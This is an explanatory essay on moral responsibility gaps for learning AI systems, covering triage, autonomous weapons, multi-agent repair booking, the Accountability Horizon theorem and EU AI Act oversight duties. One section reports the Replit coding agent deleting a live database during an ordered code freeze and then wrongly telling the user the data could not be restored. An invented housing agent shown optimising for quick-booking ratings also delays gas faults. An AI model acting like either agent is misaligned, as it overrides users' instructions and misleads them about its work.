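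These decisions work well against errors that recur and can be reversed, and against dangerous acts that someone can describe in advance. Matthias's Mars vehicle is a much harder case. A random audit would probably miss its one fatal turn, tests on familiar ground might not reveal the problem, and a second AI system judging the same camera images could make the same mistake. The mission team could still limit the vehicle's speed, keep it on mapped ground, or decide not to let it steer itself.

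## Whether loss of control removes moral responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether people who release or use an AI system are morally responsible for harm it later causes if nobody can fully supervise it. An invented case makes their answers easier to compare.

A hospital's emergency department buys a self-learning triage system that ranks arriving patients by urgency. Every week the system adjusts its ranking using records of the treatment earlier patients turned out to need. Before release, the developer checks that patients with the same symptoms get the same rank. The manual warns that rankings will change with use, and the hospital's medical director approves the purchase. A nurse can see the ranking and alter it.

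Patients who need an interpreter are more likely than others to go home before a doctor sees them, because nobody can tell them how long they will have to wait. Their records list no treatment, so the system learns to take the need for an interpreter as a sign that a case is not urgent. These patients then wait longer, more of them leave, and the next update lowers their priority further. Six months after release, they wait an hour longer on average than other patients with the same symptoms. One of them, a woman with sepsis, gets antibiotics too late and dies.

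The responsibility gap argument applies to her death as follows.

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they could have influenced whether it happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, that it might happen (the knowledge condition).
2. The woman died because of something the system learned after release.
3. Nobody could influence what the system learned, or check every ranking in time to correct it.
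4. Nobody knew, or should have known, that it would learn to delay these patients.
5. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for her death.
6. A nurse who had moved her down the queue for the same reason would be responsible.
7. Therefore there is a responsibility gap.

Matthias counted knowledge as part of control, but it helps to separate them because premise 1 requires both. The argument therefore needs only one of premises 3 and 4 to be true, and a critic who accepts premise 1 has to show that somebody met both conditions.

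Premise 6 distinguishes the case from a natural disaster. If a flood had delayed the woman's treatment, nobody would be responsible either, but few people would feel that someone ought to be. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, quotes three conditions for a gap from Himmelreich (2019), a philosopher who rejects the argument: something with only minimal agency does the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be. The overview itself uses a wider definition, under which a gap also exists when people are less responsible than the harm seems to call for.

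### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify the attack. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom the court should try when an AI system did it.

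Sparrow doesn't hold the programmers responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too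 little to deserve punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Matthias starts from a similar gap in responsibility but assumes that society cannot give up learning machines.

Sparrow thinks that requiring human approval for each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and a force that waits for approval will lose to one that does not. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on an AI system to distinguish friend from foe. Similarly, the triage nurse decides who goes next but relies on the ranking to judge who is urgent.

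How far Sparrow's argument extends beyond weapons depends on what he means by autonomy, which he deliberately leaves open. His imagined aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs and values, whereas the triage system only fits a ranking to hospital records. The triage system is unpredictable, but Sparrow accepts that unpredictability alone does not remove the responsibility of the person who gave the order. By his reasoning, the medical director is closer to the artillery officer than to the commander of the autonomous aircraft. The main difference is that an artillery officer knows roughly how far shells stray, while the director had no such estimate for the ranking.

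### Four gaps in the triage case

The woman's family may want more than blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken.

| Gap | What is missing | Whether it opens in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Disputed |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | Yes, if the nurse cannot tell the family why the woman waited |
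| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain and justify their decisions to citizens | Yes, if the hospital is public and the developer keeps the system's workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Yes, if nobody thinks it is their job to compare waiting times between groups |

The last three responsibility gaps can arise even if a system stops learning after release. A nurse may be just as unable to explain a ranking produced by a neural network that no longer changes. As an example of the gap in public accountability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not explain the failure of software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Continued learning still makes explanation harder, because an explanation that was correct in January may be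 wrong by June.

A hospital that monitors only its average waiting time can easily overlook the fourth gap. If 5% of patients need an interpreter and each waits an extra hour, the average for all patients rises by only three minutes, so the director might see nothing unusual in the monthly report.

*Responsibility Gaps* objects that these are separate problems with different causes, and that solving one can leave another in place. The hospital could publish a full explanation of the ranking without anyone being to blame for the death. But the gaps can also interact, and one can help to identify who is culpable. If the director should have assigned someone to compare waiting times and did not, that gap in active responsibility is itself a reason to blame her, so there would be no gap in culpability after the harm.

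### Tracing the death to an earlier decision

The most direct reply to the argument is that responsibility does not require control to last until the harm occurs. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, concludes that a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist is responsible. The driver could not steer at that moment but had chosen to drive despite knowing the risk. Responsible here means that blame or punishment would be justified, even if none follows.

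The chapter extends this tracing argument to commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and to people who use self-driving cars. These users cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but they know what kinds of accident are possible. Those who do not know this should have found out, because anyone who uses such a machine has a duty to consider what could go wrong.

Whether the medical director can be excused for not foreseeing the harm depends on how broadly we describe it. She could have foreseen that the system might hurt somebody, but that is true of almost any machine, and if it were enough to meet the knowledge condition, the condition would excuse hardly anyone. At the other extreme, she probably could not have foreseen that discouraged patients going home would teach the system to disregard people who need interpreters. The risk that the ranking would come to disadvantage some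 group of patients falls between these, and seems the right level of detail because it is specific enough to act on. A director aware of that risk can ask for waiting times by group every month without knowing what might cause a difference.

Even on the chapter's account, a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a care-home robot that helps residents stand up and adapts its pressure and speed to each person. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

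Porter argues that a harm caused by a machine traces back to the people who delegated the task to it, both those who put it to use and those who designed and approved it, even if they lacked control and knowledge at the time. She separates two senses of responsibility. A harm is attributable to people if it provides a basis for judging them morally, and delegation can establish this. They are blameworthy only if their decision was also wrong in some way. They may have been negligent, left moral values out of their risk assessment, or imposed a risk that the machine's purpose did not justify.

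A decision can be right and still lead to a death, which is a difficulty for tracing. Suppose that delays under the old triage method caused 20 deaths a year, that the new system reduces this to eight, and that the director compares waiting times every month. A fault could still develop and kill someone between two comparisons. On Porter's account, the death would be attributable to the director, but she might not be to blame. The driver in the epilepsy example might likewise not be to blame if no one else could take a badly injured child to hospital. But saving 12 lives a year would not be enough to settle whether the director was to blame. If most of the eight remaining deaths were among patients who needed interpreters, she would also have to justify placing so much of the risk on them.

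When a system keeps learning after release, there are more decisions to examine in tracing responsibility. If the difference in waiting times grew steadily to an hour over six months, it was already about half an hour after three months. The director did not have to predict this in January, because she could have measured it by April. Premise 4 may therefore be true when the hospital installs the system but become false long before the woman arrives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise hold that managers can be culpable for knowingly putting an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. They find this more controversial for developers, who have less power over management decisions.

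Tracing can also justify less blame than people expect. The handbook chapter compares two soldiers. One uses a pistol to kill a terror suspect. The other orders a drone to fire, and the wrong person is killed because a defect made the drone misidentify its target. The chapter says most people would consider the second soldier less responsible because the mistaken information came from the drone. Under the wider definition of a gap, this lesser responsibility could leave part of the gap open.

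### Responsibility that comes with being in command

Himmelreich attacks premise 3. He says the gap argument assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he rejects that assumption. He wants to support the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm had already suggested that a commander might be responsible in a 2017 article about collaboration between people and robots.

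The medical director could switch the system off, even though she could not decide which patient waited. If she had done so in May, the system would not have delayed the woman in June. She decided to buy the system only once, but she could have switched it off at any time while the hospital used it.

The director's power to suspend the system was a very coarse form of control. The director can also suspend a doctor, but that does not make the director responsible for every mistake the doctor makes. Unlike the system, the doctor can take the blame for a mistake. That difference seems to leave more blame unassigned when the system makes a mistake, but it does not make blaming the director any fairer. Sparrow objects on much the same grounds to holding officers responsible for weapons they could not control.

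*Responsibility Gaps* reports the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's dilemma for attempts to fill a responsibility gap by pointing to a leader's role. If the leader is blameworthy, there was no gap to fill, and if she is not, holding the role cannot make her so. The dilemma seems right about blame, but a role still affects what a person ought to know. A medical director plausibly has a duty to study waiting times by patient group, while a hospital porter does not. The director's role can therefore help to show that she met the knowledge condition, even if it cannot replace that condition.

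Records can show what the hospital director knew. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US military institute, argues that AI systems can sharpen accountability by recording what information they considered and which options they rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. It adds that an audit trail does not absolve a commander, because it provides the evidence needed to hold them to account. In the hospital, a log might show that the difference in waiting times was already visible in April and who opened the report, but it would not settle whether the director should have looked. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, an explanation that investigators can produce only after the event does not show that anybody could have predicted the behaviour.

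### Answering for harm without being at fault

Even if nobody is to blame, someone may still be able to explain, apologise or make amends. Daniel Tigard uses this possibility to deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he distinguishes several practices of responsibility and argues that other practices, such as giving reasons, can address some apparent gaps in blame. The hospital could investigate the delays, tell the family what happened and correct the ranking.

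This could give the family much of what they want, but not everything. The overview replies that if responsibility has several forms, having one does not guarantee having another. A thorough explanation might even make the problem clearer by showing that each person acted reasonably. Tigard's reply is stronger against people who conclude that if nobody is to blame, nobody has to answer at all.

Kiener proposes that people can take responsibility after the fact and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. Suppose the director retires in July and her successor meets the family. The successor can promise compensation, explain the failure and commit the hospital to changes. But she played no part in the decisions that led to the death, and it is unclear whether her apology would be genuine. Kiener draws on the philosopher David Enoch, though Enoch thinks nobody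 can choose to become blameworthy. Taking responsibility could therefore meet several of the family's needs and still leave nobody blameworthy for the death.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. In the hospital, the director would sign before the system was used on any patient. She could still refuse to use it at that point, and knowing that she would have to answer for any harm would give her a reason to check it carefully. If she did everything a careful director could, she would not be culpable for the death, but she would still have to answer for it because she had signed. The arrangement would be unfair if the hospital pressed someone who had no power to reject the system to sign.

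### Whether a gap would be a problem

*Responsibility Gaps* reports that Peter Königs calls the responsibility gap a "philosophical mirage", because AI systems do not cause harm independently of what responsible developers and users do. He thinks the harm they cause comes from human recklessness or malice. This fits a hospital that ignored the manual's warning, but not the version of the case in which the director chose the safer system and checked it every month. If that director is blameless, the question is whether there is anything wrong with having nobody to blame.

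The 2025 handbook chapter argues that two purposes of blame and punishment can be achieved in other ways. The first is prevention. An engineer can correct the ranking so that it stops delaying patients, even if nobody is punished. The second is to affirm the worth of the person who was wronged, which the chapter says a funeral can also do. The chapter does not claim that the absence of a responsible person would never matter.

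The argument about prevention is convincing for faults already found, but finding new ones depends on people looking for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. The funeral example is weaker because a funeral honours someone who has died, whatever the cause, while the woman's family may also want the hospital to acknowledge that it treated her worse than other patients.

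Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some responsibility gaps will occur and argue that society already tolerates them. For example, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their position, Simpson and Müller want society to reduce the total risk from a technology, minimise the risk to each person and demand the lowest technically feasible failure rate. On this view, if a system meets this standard, a blameless failure is not a moral problem.

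Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that this assumes what needs to be shown. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a system that keeps learning, whereas engineers know fairly well what it means for a bridge. They also worry that technical experts would set the standard alone and then sincerely conclude that they had met it. In the triage case, a developer might accept a small increase in average waiting time, but patients who need interpreters would not accept an extra hour.

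John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can be desirable when people face tragic choices, in which every option harms someone. If two patients are equally ill and only one bed is free, the person who chooses may suffer for years. *Responsibility Gaps* describes how Danaher compares delegating such choices to a machine with denying that they are tragic or making people bear the burden of choosing. He thinks delegation is sometimes best, partly because a machine feels no anguish.

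This is a good argument for a triage system that decides between two equally urgent patients. It does not excuse the delays in the invented case, which involved no tragic choice because treating the woman earlier would have made someone less urgent wait. A hospital that delegates tragic choices also needs a way to distinguish them from ordinary mistakes, or staff could describe any bad outcome as the unavoidable result of a hard decision. Danaher's worry about having nobody to punish is a separate matter for criminal law.

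### Meaningful human control

If blame after a harm is so uncertain, one response is to design systems so that someone can properly answer for them, which is an aim of "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the organisation Article 36 on British weapons, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use an account of it that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018.

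That account starts from Fischer and Ravizza, the philosophers from whom Matthias took his control condition. They hold that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that people act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They do not require "regulative control", which includes the power to bring about a different outcome. Matthias's demand for real alternatives is closer to regulative control, so it is stricter than the theory he draws on.

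Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply two conditions to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, not just to the machine.

- Tracking means that the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing means that, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

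Tracing in this sense is a condition to satisfy before anything goes wrong. The tracing argument about the epileptic driver connects a harm that has already happened to an earlier choice. The two are related because a later harm can usually be traced to a person who satisfies the condition.

A system that learns after release can stop meeting the tracking condition. The hospital's doctors want sicker patients to go first. In January, the system gave two patients with the same symptoms the same rank, even if only one needed an interpreter. By June it ranked them differently, so it was responding to the need for an interpreter, which the doctors would have rejected as a reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say in a note that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control if nobody can show that they still follow the right reasons. By contrast, a self-driving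 car might meet the condition without supervision if it stays in its own lane and the lane has signs it can read.

But tracking applies to the whole arrangement, so it can still hold when the software's ranking drifts. The hospital could run pairs of test patients through each weekly update and reject any version that ranked them differently because of an interpreter. The department as a whole would then still put sicker patients first, even if its software sometimes learned the wrong thing. How well this works depends on whether anyone thought to test for interpreters and whether the hospital finds the fault before patients are harmed.

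Whether anyone meets the tracing condition depends on what that person has to understand. If they must be able to say how the current version will rank each patient, nobody meets it after the first few updates. If they only need to know that the ranking can drift, which kinds of drift are dangerous and how to detect them, one person could still meet it. The second reading seems more reasonable, since nobody can predict every decision of a frozen neural network either. The hospital in the example fails even on this reading, because the condition requires one person who knows enough about both how the system learns and why patients leave the waiting room. The developer's engineers don't know why patients leave, and the nurse, who may know, is unaware that the system learns from it.

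The account is less clear about whose reasons should count. Managers may want a shorter average wait, while patients who need interpreters want the same treatment as everyone else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping everyone whose aims shape a system. For the fatal Uber test drive in 2018, they include the company, which wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who wanted to attract technology firms. They think both appear to bear some moral culpability. Such a map helps identify people who influenced the outcome, but it provides no way to rank their conflicting aims. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave the question of how effectively their approach closes the gaps to future work.

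### Why most philosophers do not blame the system

Sparrow's view counts against blaming the triage system itself for the ranking it produced. On this view, holding something responsible makes sense only if it could deserve punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. The hospital can switch off or retrain the system, but nothing suggests that this would hurt it. The 2025 handbook chapter likewise says that something can be responsible only if blame can affect it. It adds that this is not enough, because a dog can feel pain and we still don't hold it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

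The chapter leaves open the possibility that machines could one day feel pain. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same work, which raises the question of whether it would still be absurd to say that a machine could feel something. Porter thinks suitable future systems could bear a small share of responsibility if they learned to act out of genuine concern for others. She calls this argument speculative and accepts that no current system qualifies.

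Tigard is more willing to include today's machines. He suggests that people can hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions and correcting its behaviour, much as they do with one another. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the objection that nobody would be an appropriate subject of punishment, and its title suggests the machine as a candidate. Correcting the triage system would be useful, but it doesn't require blaming the system, just as engineers can correct a faulty thermometer without blaming it. If a machine could suffer enough to deserve punishment, people would also have duties towards it. Sparrow points out that an army would then have to mourn its robots as it mourns its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

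## When many parties share in one harm

In the triage example, one hospital ran the system and its medical director could switch it off. Many AI agents have nobody in that position, because several companies build and run them together and the agents interact with one another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Each contributor has too small a part in the harm, or knows too little about the other parts, to bear the blame for all of it.

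Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she found it. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware can also fail. Machine learning adds another level, because companies now build on ready-made models that many people helped make.

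### One harm and five contributors

Suppose a housing company uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests. A developer trained the language model, and a software firm adapted it for housing repairs and gave it a memory. The agent books visits through a second AI agent, which manages a heating contractor's diary. A tenant reports that her boiler flame has turned yellow and that she has headaches. The housing company's agent books a routine visit for nine days later, and carbon monoxide poisons her before anyone comes.

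The agent had written three notes in its memory: tenants often call dripping taps "urgent", the contractor's agent rejects urgent bookings that lack a fault code, and quick bookings earn high ratings.

| Contributor | What it did | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that acts on notes from earlier tasks | That anyone would use it for gas appliances |
| Software firm | Added the memory and tested the agent while it was empty | What the notes would say after months of use |
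| Housing company | Let the agent book visits without review and rated quick bookings highly | That gas faults now waited as long as dripping taps |
| Other tenants | Described minor repairs as urgent | That the agent learned from their messages |
| Heating contractor | Ran an agent that refused urgent bookings without a fault code | That the housing agent would respond by calling dangerous faults routine |

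Without the memory, the other tenants' messages would have affected only their own repairs. Learning after release lets people and programs with no connection to the injured tenant influence how the agent treats her. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists other influences on an agent's behaviour, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, tools and sensor data.

A mistake can also spread from one agent to the next. Artzt and deVadoss warn in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that agents may treat an earlier agent's error as fact and act on it irreversibly before a person reviews the whole chain. The contractor's agent received a request for a routine visit and had no reason to question it.

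### How far individual blame reaches

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that we can blame individuals more often than the problem suggests, partly by describing the outcome more precisely. Each contributor to the poisoning can point to the others, but if we ask who let an agent decide how long gas faults could wait, with nobody checking, the answer is the manager at the housing company who approved the arrangement.

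Thompson's view implies that the manager can be responsible even if she could not have foreseen the trouble with fault codes. He thinks it is enough that an official should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, and a manager who rewards quick bookings should expect some of them to be wrong. The software firm cannot excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have sold the same product. If that excuse worked for one firm, it would work for every competitor, and nobody would be responsible.

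Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he discusses the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig explosion killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. He writes that even after we blame everyone as much as they deserve, the harm exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. This is a problem only if blame has to add up to the harm, and it is far from obvious that it does.

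### Task, operation and outcome in the Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives from his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), instead describes the loss as permanent.

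Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, uses the case to distinguish three levels. A user authorises a task in ordinary language, such as building a database. Permissions determine which operations the agent may carry out, such as running a particular command. The outcome is the combined result of those operations. Huang argues that a user could approve 47 steps one by one without approving the outcome.

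The Replit case fits this description only partly. Deleting live records was harmful in itself, and Lemkin had forbidden changes, but the software did not enforce his instruction. Replit's remedies therefore included separating the development database from the live one and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The housing example shows the gap between operations and outcomes more clearly. An agent that arranges repairs has to be able to book routine visits, so its permissions allowed each booking. To find the fault, someone would have had to compare how long tenants with different problems waited. Huang infers from a Google DeepMind proposal that users who cannot formally specify the expected outcome have granted a licence instead of delegating a task. That seems too strict, because the housing company could specify that no gas fault may wait more than a day, even though it could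 not formally specify a good repair service.

Replit's agent produced text saying that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Such text makes it tempting to blame the program. Nissenbaum identified blaming the computer as another obstacle to accountability and, as Cooper and colleagues recount, compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund. Nothing suggests that anyone at Replit chose the deletion, but the company had decided what its agent could access.

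### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that when AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for some outcomes acceptably. They model a "human-agent collective", which consists of people and AI agents, their environment, a graph showing who influences whom, and a causal model that gives the probability of each type of outcome. A division of responsibility gives each member i, human or artificial, a share ρᵢ. It has to satisfy four axioms:

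- **Attributability:** a member can have a positive share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given the member's action and what the member knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum τ, which is greater than zero.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains when the supervisor's beliefs are known. Multiplying them gives the agent's compound autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents that belong to feedback loops with people, and let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop. The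 theorem states that no division satisfies all four axioms if

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a three-member loop, this threshold (the "accountability horizon") is about 0.67. The theorem also assumes that feedback around each loop settles into a single equilibrium, and that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on private information.

The proof considers an outcome that depends only on the members of the smallest loop, so Attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. To predict this outcome, each member has to predict at least one AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from that member. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that κᵢ is at most 1 − Λ for every member. By the Foreseeability Bound, the n shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). When Λ is above the threshold, this is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness. With three members and Λ = 0.7, the shares add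 up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

They applied the theorem to three invented cases, and none crossed the threshold. The hospital has Λ = 0.175 and the trading firm 0.621, both below 0.67, while the government office has no feedback loop. The trading firm crossed the threshold only after they raised its agents' autonomy. They also generated 3,000 random collectives and found unassigned responsibility in exactly those the theorem predicts. But they calculated the unassigned part as 1 − n(1 − Λ), which is positive precisely when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n, so the test could not have failed. They acknowledge that the test checks only the model's internal consistency.

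### Which axiom to reject

The Foreseeability Bound is the easiest axiom to reject. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. The probability of death was one in six, so under the axiom the shooter bears at most a sixth of the responsibility, and there is nobody else to bear the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even with one person, no AI and no feedback loop, although Tibebu and Shemtaga say an acceptable division always exists without a loop. Their argument assumes the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for most accidents because accidents are rare. The ordinary knowledge condition does not limit blame to the size of the risk.

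The published proof also has a gap, so it does not establish the threshold. The theorem leaves out how often an outcome usually occurs. Suppose a trading loop loses money on 80% of days. A compliance officer in the loop who knows this record but cannot follow the agents' reasoning would put the chance of a loss at 80%, yet the proof would limit that probability to 30% when Λ = 0.7. A related bound in the appendix does include the usual frequency.

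A critic can also reject Completeness. If two people together push a boulder onto someone, each may be fully to blame, so responsibility need not be a fixed amount to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom under which the shares only have to add up to some γ below 1. This raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n, or about 0.83 for three members when γ is 0.5. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, but leave a method for assigning responsibility to coalitions to a later paper.

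The model also omits earlier decisions. The company that connects the agents may not belong to the loop, and the model treats its decision to connect them as fixed. Attributability therefore gives the company no share, even though that decision is the best reason for blaming anyone in the housing example.

In another respect, the axioms are harder to satisfy than Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest. The hospital's loop contains one physician and two AI agents. The physician's share is at most 1 − 0.175 = 0.825, so software has to bear at least 17.5% of the responsibility. Anyone who thinks software cannot be responsible must conclude that the axioms also fail for this loop, even though it is far below the threshold.

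### Organisations, named owners and records

A company can be held responsible for harm that no single employee controlled. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that corporate law already assigns liability to the firm as a single entity, and proposes similar structures for groups of AI agents. There is also a moral reason to hold a company responsible, because it can combine information its employees hold separately and change the procedures that led to the harm. If one team at the housing company saw the agent's ratings while another received complaints about slow boiler repairs, neither team could have diagnosed the fault alone, but the company could have, so it is fair to say it should have known.

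The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, describing a "problem of no hands" in which a group is responsible although none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* also discusses whether blaming a group is unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Thompson accepts fines and condemnation for organisations, whether or not they are moral agents, but objects to blaming only the organisation, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused.

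Holding a company responsible is also less helpful when several companies contribute to a harm. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that human organisations have a chain of command that shows who is ultimately responsible, and that groups of AI agents do not. An agent that assigns work to others sees little of their reasoning. But the company that runs an agent still has a chain of command, so the harder problem is dividing responsibility between companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties do not adequately solve this. Huang cites a review of 30 leading agents that found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 of them.

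Artzt and deVadoss want companies to explicitly assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In the housing example, the software firm could agree to test how stored notes affect the handling of gas faults, the contractor could agree to report every urgent booking its agent refuses, and the housing company could agree to check waiting times each week.

Thompson would appoint overseers within each organisation, with precise duties to monitor how it works and to change its structure or recommend changes. If they neglect those duties, we know whom to blame even when many people contributed to the harm. He wants these to be new posts rather than duties added to existing jobs. Overseers should be both independent and well informed, but these aims can conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendly colleagues. Investigators also need to name individuals. The commission on the attacks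 of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals and wrote that "information was not shared", so its readers could not tell whose job to redesign.

Records can show how the contributions combined. If the housing agent's log lists the notes it retrieved for each booking, an investigator can remove the note about fault codes and run the request again to see whether the outcome changes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly bases its method on how the outcome would change if one agent had acted differently. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harms through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". Better access to an agent's reasoning also lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy, as Tibebu and Shemtaga define it, so even in their model, transparency can bring a collective back below the threshold.

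Many companies do not yet have such records. According to Huang, only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Even a complete log shows only what caused the harm. It might show that the harm would not have happened without other tenants' exaggerated messages, but those tenants had no reason to think that calling a dripping tap urgent could endanger anyone. The housing company knew that its agent learned from those messages, so it had much more reason to check what the agent was learning.

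## What happens to the person named as supervisor

Even when several companies build and run an AI system, the law may require one of them to assign a particular person to oversee it. Suppose a recruitment agency uses an AI system that ranks 400 job applications a day and rejects most of them. The agency makes one of its recruiters the system's supervisor and lets her change any ranking. If she examined every application, she would have 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A year later, it emerges that the system has been rejecting qualified applicants over 50. The agency's managers point out that the recruiter could have overridden every one of those rejections.

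### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 14, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that lets the supervisor do the following.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What this means for the recruiter | What makes it hard |
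|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of application it ranks badly, and notice when that changes | The limits move if the system keeps learning |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that she may accept a ranking only because the system produced it | Awareness alone does little to prevent the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or just a position in the list | An update can change what a score means |
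| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite a rejected applicant to an interview | She has to find the wrong rejections first |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the ranking off | Someone then has to read 400 applications a day |

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, in this case the agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

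A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Neither article penalises the individual supervisor, but her employer can still discipline her, and she may face claims or charges under other laws. If the agency never trained her, or gave her only 72 seconds per application, she could cite Article 26 in her defence and argue that the agency breached its own duty first.

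Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes a commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, who teaches European law there. Fink judges whether oversight is effective by the supervisor's authority, understanding of the system and work environment. The recruiter has the authority, at least formally, but her workload leaves her little chance to use it.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

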